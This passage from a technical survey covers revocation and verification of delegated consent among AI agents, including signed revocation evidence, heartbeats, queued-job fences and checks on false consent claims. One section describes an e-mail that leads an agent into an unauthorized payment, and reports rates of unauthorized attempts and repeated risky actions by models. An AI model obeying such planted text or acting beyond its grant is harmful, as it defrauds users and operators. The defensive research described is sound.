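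The experiments are narrow. Choi and colleagues built all the cases from a few fixed patterns, used few models and ran each open-weight model once per case. Human reviewers checked a sample of 58 cases and eventually agreed with all 142 of its reference decisions, so the answer key seems reliable. But the scores don't show how often agents would face such cases in real work.

### Revoking one link across organisations

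A ledger of grants is enough if one party can read all of it. It is harder to agree on who has lost access if the hospital, the laboratory and the contractor each keep their own records. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, preprint, August 2026) proposes a way to reach that agreement using signed evidence.

VERA applies the third rule from above. If G is the graph, e is the withdrawn arrow and reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of arrows connects to the root, the agents that should lose access are

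reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where the backslash means "except those in". These are the agents for which every chain from the root passed through e.

Under the formula, a full cascade can stop too many agents, as with the contractor in World B, while a cascade that stays within one organisation's systems can stop too few. In World A, the laboratory might shut off its own agents while the contractor's agent, which runs on another company's computers, carries on.

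When several grants are withdrawn at once, software that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results can fail to stop every agent that has lost permission. In World B, withdrawing only the hospital's grant to the laboratory stops only the laboratory. Withdrawing only the hospital's grant to the contractor stops nobody, because the contractor still has access through the laboratory. Combining these results would stop only the laboratory, but withdrawing both grants leaves the contractor without permission too. In tests on random graphs with nearly 40,000 sets of two to four withdrawn grants, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of these sets.

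VERA requires each organisation to sign the grants that its agents give, and also a complete list of the grants that its agents have accepted. After a withdrawal, a relying agent receives one list of agents that keep access and another of agents that lose it. It checks that:

1. Every agent on the first list has a chain of signed grants from the root, none of them withdrawn.
2. For every agent on the second list, each grant it had accepted is either withdrawn or comes from another agent on that list.
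3. No agent is on both lists, and together they match a signed roster of everyone who had access before.

The second check stops somebody from cutting off the contractor by leaving the hospital's direct grant out of the evidence. The third stops them from leaving out an agent. The relying agent doesn't have to ask a central service, but the organisations need a common body to sign the roster.

Liu and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a software framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had permission from more than one source. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant:

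| Rule | Stopped exactly the right agents |
|---|---|
| VERA | 100% |
| Full cascade | 35.7% |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% |

VERA's 100% is expected because its own formula defines "the right agents". The other two figures are more informative, but they depend on the workflows Liu and colleagues chose. The repeated runs add little because they were nearly identical. The software also rejected all 500 unauthorized revocations and all 260 attempts to leave out an accepted grant. With 2,000 agents, finding those that lose access took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the evidence took about half a second.

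Liu and colleagues examined 28 open-source LangGraph applications to see whether shared agents occur outside their own tests. Of the 47 graphs they extracted, 31 had a point with several incoming arrows. But these arrows show how control passes between parts of a program, often without any transfer of permission, so the count is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

VERA depends on organisations not signing contradictory evidence and on the relying agent having already received the revocation, which can take time to arrive. The evidence is about two-thirds as large as the full signed graph, so the hospital's partners could learn a good deal about one another's contractors.

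The rule assumes that any one chain of grants is enough. If the contractor needed approval from both the hospital's ethics committee and its data office, losing either approval should stop the contractor, but VERA's formula would let it continue with the other alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different formula.

VERA also does not decide which grants the hospital should withdraw. If the hospital cut off the laboratory because the study had ended, the contractor's separate project can reasonably continue. If the reason was that the contractor had leaked the laboratory's data, the hospital must remember to withdraw the contractor's own grant too.

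### Copies and new versions of an agent

This kind of graph records whether an agent has a right, but not how much use the right allows. Suppose the laboratory's agent may use 40 GPU-hours a day and replaces itself with two improved copies. If each copy inherits the full permission, the laboratory can use 80 GPU-hours a day.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a ledger that divides an agent's permission among its copies. With two copies, one might get 25 GPU-hours and the other 15. The ledger stops the old agent and starts the new ones in a single step, so they can't all use the same allowance. Reverting to an earlier version of the software doesn't restore hours the agent has already used.

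Zhu and Wang are also stricter than VERA about revocation. When somebody revokes an ancestor's authority, every descendant that depends on it loses that authority too, including a copy that was offline at the time and tries to act later. A descendant can continue only if it gets a new grant from an independent source. VERA suits a shared agent that many others rely on, because the agent keeps running as long as one source of permission remains. For patient data, Zhu and Wang's approach seems safer because the hospital would have to approve the agent again before it could continue, though this would interrupt some work.

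Zhu and Wang prove that their rules hold if every protected action passes through the ledger's checks. The proof doesn't cover actions outside those checks, such as a copy using patient rows it already has. Their software made the expected decision in all 64 test runs, which covered 32 cases they had defined themselves.

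## How long withdrawn consent keeps having effects

Suppose the hospital withdraws its grant to the laboratory at noon, and everyone agrees which agents should now stop. The laboratory's access token may still work until one o'clock. A job its agent queued in the morning may run that night. The patient rows the laboratory has copied will stay on its computers unless somebody deletes them.

### Credentials that still work

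The simplest safeguard is an expiry time. If every token lasts an hour, no token works for more than an hour after the withdrawal, even if the server that accepts it receives no notice. Shorter lifetimes leave less time for misuse but require more renewals. An agent that runs continuously needs 24 tokens a day if each lasts an hour and 288 if each lasts five minutes.

Websites had this problem before agents did. A website's certificate may be valid for months, so issuers need a way to withdraw it if somebody steals its key. They first published revocation lists for browsers to download, and later added OCSP, a protocol for checking a single certificate. But if the issuer's server doesn't respond, the browser has to either block a website that is probably fine or accept a certificate that may no longer be valid. Many browsers accepted the certificate, so an attacker who could block the check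 could keep using a stolen key. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, estimates that a withdrawn certificate can stay usable for hours or days under these methods.

Agents' credentials can use the same methods and a few others:

| Method | How the server learns of the withdrawal | How long the old credential may work |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | It doesn't, but the credential runs out | For the rest of its lifetime |
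| Status list | It downloads a list of withdrawn credentials | Until the next download |
| Check at each use | It asks the issuer before it answers | Hardly at all, if the issuer responds |
| Notice | The issuer sends it a message | Until the message takes effect |
| Heartbeat | Regular signed messages stop coming | Usually less than a minute |
| Use limit | The issuer refuses to renew the credential | For the uses that are left |

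W3C's status list has one bit for each credential, so credential 7 is withdrawn if bit 7 is 1. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. To check a credential, a server downloads the whole list, so the publisher doesn't learn which credential the server is checking. If the connection fails and the server keeps using its last copy, it may accept a withdrawn credential indefinitely.

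Checking at each use avoids old information but makes every request slower. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes this as a basic trade-off, because a token that a server can check entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. Longer delegation chains can add to the wait. If a server has to check three grants in turn and each check takes 50 milliseconds, the checks add 150 milliseconds to every request. Deochake's comparison lists a delay of 15 to 60 minutes before a revocation takes effect under OAuth's version of this method, but that figure is the lifetime of a typical token and applies to servers that skip the check or reuse an old result.

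Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, proposes *heartbeats* so that the server doesn't need to contact anyone. In the hospital example, they would work like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the hospital's agent signs a short message containing the current time period and sends it to the laboratory's agent.
2. The laboratory's agent includes the latest heartbeat whenever it identifies itself to a server.
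3. The server checks the signature with a public key it already has, and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent.
4. To withdraw its consent, the hospital stops sending heartbeats.

After that, the old credential works for at most

W + Δ + ε

where W is the greatest age at which the server still accepts a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the possible clock error. Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds, with a worst case of 40 seconds. He also tested the method on real language-model agents, and a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels lost access within the limit. He reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which compares those 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

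The limit holds only if the clocks roughly agree, the server received the hospital's public key beforehand and nobody steals the matching secret key. A thief could keep producing heartbeats after the withdrawal, and the hospital would then have to reach every server over the network to stop the thief. Deochake therefore wants the key kept in protected hardware. A network fault can also cut off a laboratory that still has consent, because the server can't distinguish a lost heartbeat from a withdrawal.

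None of these methods is well established for agents that work across several organisations. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online logins, concludes that existing methods work well for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation. It describes revocation as "largely unsolved" for chains of tokens whose permissions agents narrow offline. When an agent is retired or compromised, the paper also recommends removing its whole identity from every connected system, since revoking its current credentials isn't enough. The hospital could do this on its own systems, but it can't delete the agent's account at the contractor.

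### Notices that arrive but change nothing

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) showed in an experiment that a server can confirm a revocation notice without anything changing. Sending a notice to every server may therefore be no faster than waiting for a token to expire. Two of the three researchers also worked on VERA.

One experiment used eight gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools and refuse calls made without permission. Each gateway kept its own copy of the permissions. Two receivers accepted revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its gateways. The receiver still confirmed and stored the notice, but the notice never reached its four gateways. Of 225 calls in total, 112 went to these gateways, which allowed them all, and every one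 changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separate set of computers.

The failure rate of about 50% says nothing about how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had decided in advance which calls would go to which gateway. The experiment does show why a confirmation is not enough. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | In the hospital example |
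|---|---|
| C0 | The hospital records the withdrawal |
| C1 | The notice is in a queue, ready to send |
| C2 | The receiver confirms the notice |
| C3 | The receiver stores it |
| C4 | Every gateway refuses the old credential |
| C5 | No action under the old credential takes effect during a set observation period |

The hospital needs evidence for C0, C4 and C5 before it can call the revocation complete. Monitoring only C0 through C3 can't show that the revocation succeeded, because a failed one may look the same at those stages. Even C5 covers only the listed gateways and calls, and only until the observation period ends.

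In another test, an agent using GPT-4.1 mini worked on ten tasks, twice under each condition. When the notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 later calls. When the notice got only as far as the receiver, the gateways allowed 344 calls, 145 of which changed something. The agent presumably made so many more calls because it got no signal to stop.

### How many actions can follow a withdrawal

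The damage depends on what an agent does before the withdrawal of consent takes effect. A person who clicks once a second can make 60 unauthorized requests in a minute, while an agent can make thousands. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), a data engineer at the identity software company Okta, therefore measures the delay in actions instead of the usual seconds.

His preprint from March gives an upper bound for each of four methods. In the formulas, v is the number of actions per tick (a tick is an abstract unit of time), d is the network delay, c is the interval between checks, L is the credential's lifetime and n is the number of uses it allows. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which an agent updated customer records at 100 actions per tick:

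| Method | Maximum number of actions after withdrawal | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | v × d | 500 |
| Regular checks | v × (d + c) | 2,400 |
| Expiry | v × L | 6,000 |
| Use limit | n | 50 |

The first, third and fourth results follow directly from Parakhin's settings, which were a delay of 5 ticks, a lifetime of 60 ticks and a limit of 50 uses. He says the result for regular checks also matches his formula exactly, but his calculation uses a delay of 1 tick and a check interval of 23. With the delay of 5 ticks that he lists for this scenario, the formula gives 2,800. The simulated result is below that bound, so it is consistent with the formula but doesn't match it exactly.

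Other settings would change the ranking. Expiry after 5 ticks would allow 500 actions, the same as immediate notice, and a use limit of 1,000 would allow more actions than either. A use limit guarantees fewer actions than immediate notice only if n is smaller than v × d. If the laboratory's agent made one query per tick, it could make 5 more queries before a notice arrived, but up to 50 under Parakhin's use limit.

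His last formula is useful because it doesn't contain v. However fast the agent is, it has to ask for a new credential after n actions, and the hospital can refuse. In exchange, the agent has to renew its credential more often. With a limit of 50, 2% of actions require a renewal, and with a limit of 10, 10% do.

In Parakhin's two other scenarios, use limits didn't come first. These are the average numbers of unauthorized actions in ten runs:

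| Method | Banking | Sudden unusual activity |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Regular checks | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Use limit | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The banking results are also easy to predict. The withdrawal affected a chain of three agents, each of which acted in about half of the ticks. A notice took 10 ticks to arrive, so one would expect 3 × 0.5 × 10 = 15 unauthorized actions. The credentials had 20 ticks left at withdrawal, so the same calculation gives 30 if they are left to expire. The agents acted so slowly that a limit of 60 uses hardly restricted them.

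In the other scenario, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 actions per tick, and the system automatically withdraws its access. Parakhin reports that expiry allowed 184 times as many unauthorized actions as use limits. But the credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and he stopped the simulation after 300, so none of them expired. If he had run it twice as long, the number of unauthorized actions under expiry would have more than doubled. Regular checks did best because the agent happened to make its next check about two ticks after the withdrawal.

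Parakhin points out that the bound also applies to each credential separately. Ten agents that each hold a 50-use credential can make 500 queries in total, unless they have to share one allowance, as copies of an agent do when they divide its GPU-hours.

A more serious problem is that each agent in Parakhin's simulation counts its own remaining uses and asks for a new credential when the count reaches zero. A dishonest agent could stop counting, so the hospital should rely on its own server's query meter. That is easy with one server. If eight servers accept the same credential and each allows 50 uses, the agent gets 400. The servers could share one count, but they would then have to exchange messages before answering, which brings back some of the delay that use limits were meant to avoid.

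The number of actions is also only a rough measure of harm. A compromised agent could choose the 50 most damaging actions, as Parakhin acknowledges, and a single query might export the whole patient dataset. For data, limiting the number of rows would make more sense.

Parakhin concludes that agents that perform more than about ten operations a second shouldn't have time-limited credentials. Limiting both time and number of uses would be safer. With only a use limit, an agent that makes one query a day could take seven weeks to use its last 50 queries. If the credential also expires after an hour, that agent can make at most one more query at that rate, while a fast agent still has to stop after 50.

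### Credentials as cached copies

Parakhin bases his four methods on *cache coherence*, a problem in chip design. Each processor in a computer keeps copies of some data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one processor changes a value, the copies in the other caches become out of date. Designers can notify every cache at once, let copies expire after a fixed time, or make processors fetch fresh copies at certain points in a program.

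In the analogy, a credential is a copy of the hospital's decision to give access, and a withdrawal changes the original. Sending notices corresponds to notifying every cache, expiry works the same way in both cases, and a use limit makes the agent fetch a fresh copy after n actions. Parakhin also matches the four states of a standard chip protocol, MESI, to the states of a credential:

| State in a cache | State of a credential |
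|---|---|
| Modified | The agent can pass the permission on |
| Exclusive | Only this agent has the permission |
| Shared | Several agents have it |
| Invalid | The issuer has withdrawn it |

The analogy helps because chip designers have studied these methods for decades and know the drawbacks of each. It also shows why a short delay doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a fast processor can read an old value many times before the update arrives.

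But chips are much more predictable than organisations. A chip's wiring delivers an update and the processor always applies it, while the contractor's agent may be offline or may ignore the notice. MESI also has no equivalent of a credential that runs out of uses, or of the rule that the laboratory can't pass on more access than it has. Parakhin acknowledges such differences and claims only that the two systems behave alike in certain respects. He compared their possible state changes one by one, without using proof software.

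One rule he took from chips seems unsuitable for consent. On a chip, only one processor at a time may change a value, so in his model only one agent at a time can hold a given permission in a form it can pass on. But a hospital might reasonably want two research partners to be able to pass the same permission on to contractors they hire.

The comparison with a cache fails completely once an agent has read the information. Refreshing a cache replaces the old value, but invalidating a credential doesn't remove the patient records the agent has already read.

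### Jobs that are already in a queue

Even if every server refuses the laboratory's old token at 12:01, work that the laboratory started earlier may continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a counterexample to the usual ways of checking that an agent has stopped. With the hospital's agents, it might go like this:

1. At 9:00, the laboratory's agent asks the hospital's data server to prepare an export of patient rows for the night. The server checks the token and approves the export.
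2. The agent puts a message in the contractor's queue that will start the export at 2:00.
3. At noon, the hospital withdraws its consent. It asks for the laboratory's task to be cancelled and gets a confirmation, it revokes the token, and the laboratory's program ends.
4. At 2:00, the contractor's agent finds the message and starts the export. The server approved it in the morning and doesn't check the token again.

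All three observations at noon were correct, but none of them covered the message in the queue. The cancellation is particularly easy to misunderstand because, in both MCP and A2A, it is a request. A confirmation means that the other side has accepted the request or will try to stop, but some of the work may still finish.

Suppose a contractor's agent loses permission for one job but still has permission for a separate project. Shutting down the agent could stop that project too, but leaving it running could let it use the project's permission to carry out the old job. Zhu and Wang want to stop everything that depends on the withdrawn permission and nothing else.

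### The cut, the fences and the messages

Their protocol begins with a *cut*, a permanent ledger entry that retires the grant. From then on, nobody can issue or pass on a permission under that grant. The entry also sets a final list of the services that might still act under the grant and the messages agents have already sent under it.

The cut doesn't stop a job that already has permission, so each service on the list then installs a *fence*. From then on, the service refuses every action that depends on the withdrawn grant, even one whose preparations it had already approved. The hospital's data server would therefore refuse the export at 2:00.

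Some time passes between the cut and each fence. Suppose the data server accepts one query after the cut, then installs its fence and receives a second. It refuses the second query but can't undo the first. It has to issue a signed receipt that identifies the first query and shows that it came before the fence. The order of entries in the server's own log establishes which came first, so the clocks of different organisations don't have to agree.

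Each service then accounts for everything that could still use the grant, including credentials, queued jobs, timers and reservations. A job must end, have a receipt showing that it came before the fence, or move to another valid grant. Moving a job requires a new decision to authorize it and can't change what the job does or widen its effects. If the job needed two approvals and the hospital has withdrawn one, the other isn't enough.

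Messages between services need to be tracked separately. The contractor might report an empty outgoing queue just before sending a message, and the data server might report an empty incoming queue just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, but neither would include the message. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique number, and each number on the list of sent messages must match exactly one outcome: a service accepted the message, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

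The protocol combines the services' signed reports into one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The withdrawn grant can't cause any new action at the listed services | All fences are in place, and every job and message has an outcome |
| Not quiescent | Something is still active | The message is waiting in the contractor's queue, which has no fence |
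| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The contractor's cloud provider doesn't respond |

If the hospital knows about an active job, the verdict is "not quiescent", even if some evidence is missing. An "indeterminate" verdict doesn't become "quiescent", however long the provider stays silent.

### What Zhu and Wang tested

Zhu and Wang wrote a small implementation and tested it on 17 cases. The most informative ones began in the same way, with a separate program that had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it:

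| Attempt to stop the action | Result |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | The action took effect in 2 of 2 cases |
| Cancellation and a cut, without a fence | The action took effect in 1 of 1 case |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | The fence blocked the action in 2 of 2 cases |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded the permissions before the cut. Other cases covered missing fences, messages in transit and jobs that moved to another grant. The software gave the expected result in all 17 cases, and a separately written checker agreed. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways and recalculated the hashes to match. The checker rejected all 44, so it must have checked what the records meant as well as their hashes.

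These results show that the code follows the design in cases its designers chose. The tests used no network or outside provider, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a local file, so the results don't show that the protocol works with real services. Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never wrongly declares a grant quiescent, but the proof assumes that the list of services is complete and that every action passes through a fence. If the laboratory has an old interface to the data server that nobody put on the list, the verdict can be wrong.

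Some providers also make a positive verdict impossible. Suppose the contractor's queue runs at a company that won't list pending jobs, install a fence, set a reliable expiry time or confirm that a job has ended. The hospital would see the same thing whether or not a job was waiting. No protocol can resolve this from the outside, so the verdict stays "indeterminate".

The hospital can still limit an unknown job in the contractor's queue, because it controls the fence on its own data server. The job can't fetch new rows through that server, but it can analyse rows the contractor already has.

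### Data that agents have already copied

Changing a credential does not affect data that has already left the hospital. Parakhin writes that an agent that has read 50 records still has their content after revocation, and Zhu and Wang's verdict does not cover information an agent has already seen.

Besides the copies in backups and agents' memories, a patient row may survive in a log of the agent's conversations or in a table of averages. If the laboratory trained a model on the row, the row may have influenced the model's weights.

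What the hospital can do is attach duties to the data. In the notation for social commitments, the main one would be

C(laboratory, hospital, the hospital withdraws consent, the patient rows are gone)

The laboratory has to accept the deletion clause before it receives any rows, because afterwards the hospital has little left to bargain with. The clause also has to stay in force after the grant ends. If withdrawal ended the whole agreement, the hospital would lose the clause just when it needed it.

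A useful clause would be more specific than "delete the data". It might contain these terms:

- **At once:** stop querying the dataset and stop passing rows on.
- **Within one day:** forward the withdrawal to everyone who received rows.
- **Within two weeks:** delete the rows, including copies in agents' notes and backups, and send a signed confirmation.
- **Allowed to remain:** published averages, and the log entries that show who received what.

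The signed confirmation doesn't prove deletion, but the hospital can hold the laboratory to it if a copy turns up later.

The laboratory has to put the same duties into its agreement with the contractor, and the contractor has to put them into its agreements with anyone further down the chain. Each organisation also needs a list of the recipients, or it won't know where to send the notice.

If a patient withdraws her own consent, the GDPR adds further duties. Under Article 7, the withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of her data unlawful. Article 17 generally lets her demand erasure if the hospital has no other legal ground for using the data, though there are exceptions, including for some research. If the hospital has to erase the data, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. These rules protect the patient and don't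 automatically apply when the hospital ends a contract with the laboratory for its own reasons.

An organisation must also be able to show that it complied with the GDPR, which is difficult when several companies share the work. Jenkins and colleagues point out that another company may control the logs that an investigator needs. Keeping more logs also creates a privacy risk, because a detailed record of a medical agent's actions may itself contain intimate information about patients. The researchers suggest different retention rules for routine data and for evidence, and limits on who can read the records of an incident. The hospital, for example, could log "5,000 rows sent to the laboratory on 3 October" without including the rows themselves.

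### Grace periods

A *grace period* lets an agent keep working for a short time after its permission ends or comes into doubt. Kadaboina leaves open whether running tasks should get one when terms change, and the same question comes up when a party withdraws consent.

Without a grace period, an agent that stops in the middle of an update may leave a database half changed, and a laboratory may lose a day of GPU time because its job was stopped ten minutes before the end. Networks also fail, so a missing heartbeat often doesn't mean that anyone has withdrawn consent. Deochake offers grace periods as one of three ways to keep agents working through such faults, along with heartbeats prepared in advance and several delivery routes. With these measures, he reports, servers wrongly refused only 0.01% of requests even when the network lost many messages.

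However, a compromised agent gets the same extra time. At 100 queries a second, a 30-second grace period allows 3,000 more queries. Heartbeats prepared in advance have the same effect if the agent already holds them when the hospital withdraws its consent. Deochake's 40-second limit would hold only if the calculation included the extra time.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, take the stricter view. In their design for chains of agents, a server refuses a request by default if required security information about the chain is missing or out of date. That makes sense for exporting patient rows, where a wrong refusal causes a delay and a wrong approval can't be undone. It would be a poor rule for an agent that monitors patients' heart rates, since a network fault could then stop an alarm. Their design is theoretical, and they haven't measured how often such refusals would interrupt legitimate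 work.

The grace period should also depend on why the hospital withdrew. If the hospital suspects that someone has taken over the laboratory's agent, there should be no grace period. If the study has ended early, giving the agent a few hours to finish a calculation may do no harm, provided that it can't fetch new rows.

The hospital could therefore withdraw the old grant immediately and issue a new one for the remaining work. The new grant might let the laboratory's agent save the counts it has already computed, release its reserved GPU-hours and report which rows it has deleted, but not query the dataset. It would expire at six o'clock. The laboratory could then finish in an orderly way, and no server would have to accept a withdrawn credential.

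## Detecting false claims of consent

Suppose the contractor's agent asks the hospital's data agent for the diagnoses of 200 patients and says that it has permission. That claim can be false in at least seven ways, and a check that catches one often misses the others:

| What is wrong | Example | Check that catches it | Is cryptography enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged record | The contractor writes a grant in the hospital's name | Verify the signature with a key from a separate source | Yes, unless somebody has stolen the key |
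| Real record reused | The hospital approved one export, and the contractor's agent asks for a second | Look up earlier uses of that approval | No, somebody has to keep count |
| Consent since withdrawn | The hospital signed on Monday and withdrew on Wednesday | Look up the current status | Partly, because a signed status report can be out of date |
| Consent stretched to another purpose | The grant covers a diabetes study, and the contractor wants to train a product | Compare the request with the purpose in the grant | Only for limits written as exact fields |
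| Consent from someone not entitled to give it | A ward secretary opens the whole dataset | Check the issuer's authority | No, a signature shows who granted access, not whether they had the right to |
| Relayed claim that nobody checked | The laboratory's agent writes "the hospital is fine with this" | Ask for the signed original, or ask the hospital | Yes, if there is a signed original |
| Valid signature from a misled signer | An official approves an export after reading a false summary | Confirm the facts with an independent source | No |

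An honest agent can make a false claim of consent, for example by repeating a request because a reply got lost or by passing on a mistake it believes.

### Checking the contractor's request

The data agent should run its checks in a fixed order and refuse as soon as one fails. Along with its request, the contractor's agent sends the hospital's grant to the laboratory and the laboratory's grant to the contractor. It says that it needs the diagnoses "to validate the study's results". Two of the steps need judgement about meaning:

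1. Signature. The data agent checks both signatures with public keys it already had. It also makes the contractor's agent sign a fresh random number, to show that the agent holds the key named in the laboratory's grant.
2. Issuer's entitlement (judgement). The hospital's research office signed the first grant. Somebody has to decide whether that office may open the diagnosis table to outsiders, and whether the hospital may lawfully share the data at all. Lawyers and the ethics committee can settle this in advance and give the data agent a list of which keys may grant what.
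3. Chain of grants. The hospital's grant must name the laboratory and allow it to delegate, and the laboratory's grant must name the contractor. A later grant can't be broader than an earlier one. If the hospital allowed 500 rows and the laboratory's grant says 1,000, the data agent refuses.
4. Purpose (judgement). The hospital's grant is for "the diabetes study". Validating the results is probably part of the study, but comparing the two phrases letter by letter won't settle it.
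5. Current status. The data agent looks for a withdrawal of either grant. A relying agent outside the hospital would also have to allow for delayed news and for a log that shows different versions to different readers.
6. Prior use. If the hospital approved a single export, the data agent checks whether anyone has already made it.
7. Enforcement at the resource. The database itself releases 200 diagnoses and no other columns. Without this, somebody could still talk the data agent into sending the whole table after it had made every check correctly.

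Ordinary software can do the other five steps, and part of the purpose check, if the grants state their limits in exact fields. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), trusted software turns a user's permission into a grant that lists the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the places where results may go and how often agents may delegate it. Later grants can only narrow these limits. A server can then refuse to send diagnoses to an unlisted address. But somebody still has to decide whether validation belongs to the study, and the contractor may be lying about why it wants the rows.

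Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small program, called a broker, that does much of the mechanical checking. It sits between agents and their tools and checks each token's signature, holder, limits and revocation status. They assume that an attacker fully controls the agent's model, so the model plays no part in the decision.

The broker took 2.6 microseconds per decision, withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery test is weak evidence, because random guesses practically never match a keyed hash. The researchers also simulated 2,000 delegations in which an attacker took over a sub-agent. The sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, exactly those in its task, and all 8,100 with one broad credential shared by all agents. As the researchers expected, an attacker who could impersonate the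 victim's agent could still use its stolen token. They tested the broker with a scripted agent, not a live language model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

Few developers get such checks by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran their scenario in the agent framework LangGraph and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of their eight requirements, which include narrowing permissions at each delegation and making authorization decisions outside the model. MCP's specification met some, mostly only in part, but doesn't narrow permissions from agent to agent. Operators also often skip the authentication that MCP offers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, found that over 40% of 7,973 live servers offered tools without any authentication.

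### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that is led to use its broad rights by someone who lacks them. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler was allowed to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it for debugging output and named as the output file the billing file in that directory, which the user had no right to change. The compiler overwrote the bills.

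At the hospital, the data agent could become the deputy. It can read every record, while the contractor's agent might be allowed only to count patients. If the data agent treats the contractor's request as its own task, it will fetch the rows with its own rights. The usual remedy is to send the contractor's credential to the database with the query, so the database applies the contractor's rights.

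False claims of consent are harder to detect with language models, because the misleading request may be a sentence in a document instead of a command from a known caller. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through, and the bank cannot tell that the request came from an e-mail. Reid and colleagues add that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as approved.

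Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports that after reading such text, 12 cheaper models that companies might use for high-volume work attempted unauthorized actions 60.3% of the time on average. The average for 15 flagship models was 18.9%. Individual models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never attempted the action, to GPT-4o mini, which always did. When the text described the action as necessary for the user's task, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28% to 100% and Mistral Large's from 3% to 46%.

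These attempts took place in a sandbox, so they don't show how often real systems would allow the action. The two averages also have no error margins, and the scenarios in the paired comparison come from one author.

Whether an attempt succeeds depends on what the surrounding software checks. Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them restrict which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether a specific call, with its amount and recipient, is allowed. An agent with a payment tool can therefore pay any account whose ID is in the right format.

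Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with lists that the operator wrote and the model can't change. It denied all 48 prepared attacks, and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and could adjust. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because such a value isn't above any limit. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but with so few tested, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26%.

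A gate of this kind, like Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, stops only actions outside the grant. Suppose the laboratory's agent is allowed to send rows to the contractor, and a misleading e-mail persuades it to send 200 rows that nobody needs. The recipient is approved and the number is within the limit, so the gate lets the rows through.

### One approval, two bookings

Single-use tokens don't prevent an agent from using the same approval twice with different tokens. Suppose the laboratory's director approves one booking of 20 extra GPU-hours. The pool books them, but its reply gets lost. The laboratory's agent can't tell whether the booking worked, so it obtains a new token under the same approval and books another 20 hours. The director didn't approve this second booking, even though the agent used each token only once.

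Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often models request an equivalent action again when the result of the first request is unclear. They tested models from three families on 282 risky actions, such as payments, and staged four kinds of unclear result. The models repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. Every run included one of these problems, so the rates in normal use would be much lower.

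Their defence, CapLease, keeps count of the approval instead of the token:

1. The server records the director's approval with the exact action and the number of times it may happen, here once.
2. If the agent asks for another token, the server finds this record and doesn't add to the allowance.
3. Just before the booking, the server marks the allowance as in use and creates a key for it. This is a single step, so two copies of the agent can't both start.
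4. The agent sends the key with the booking. If the reply gets lost, it sends the same key again, and the pool returns the earlier receipt instead of booking twice.

If the director allows b bookings, then

bookings made ≤ bookings started ≤ allowances issued ≤ b

In the tests, CapLease allowed the first action and blocked every repeat. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the token.

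The first inequality holds only if the pool recognises repeated keys. When Xu and colleagues tested a recipient that didn't, some actions happened twice. The server must also recognise requests for the same action when they are worded differently. With rules written for each tool, it treated 0.9% of equivalent requests as new, compared with 13.9% without those rules. The whole defence also relies on honest descriptions of the tools. When the researchers labelled actions with side effects as read-only, 97% of their 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

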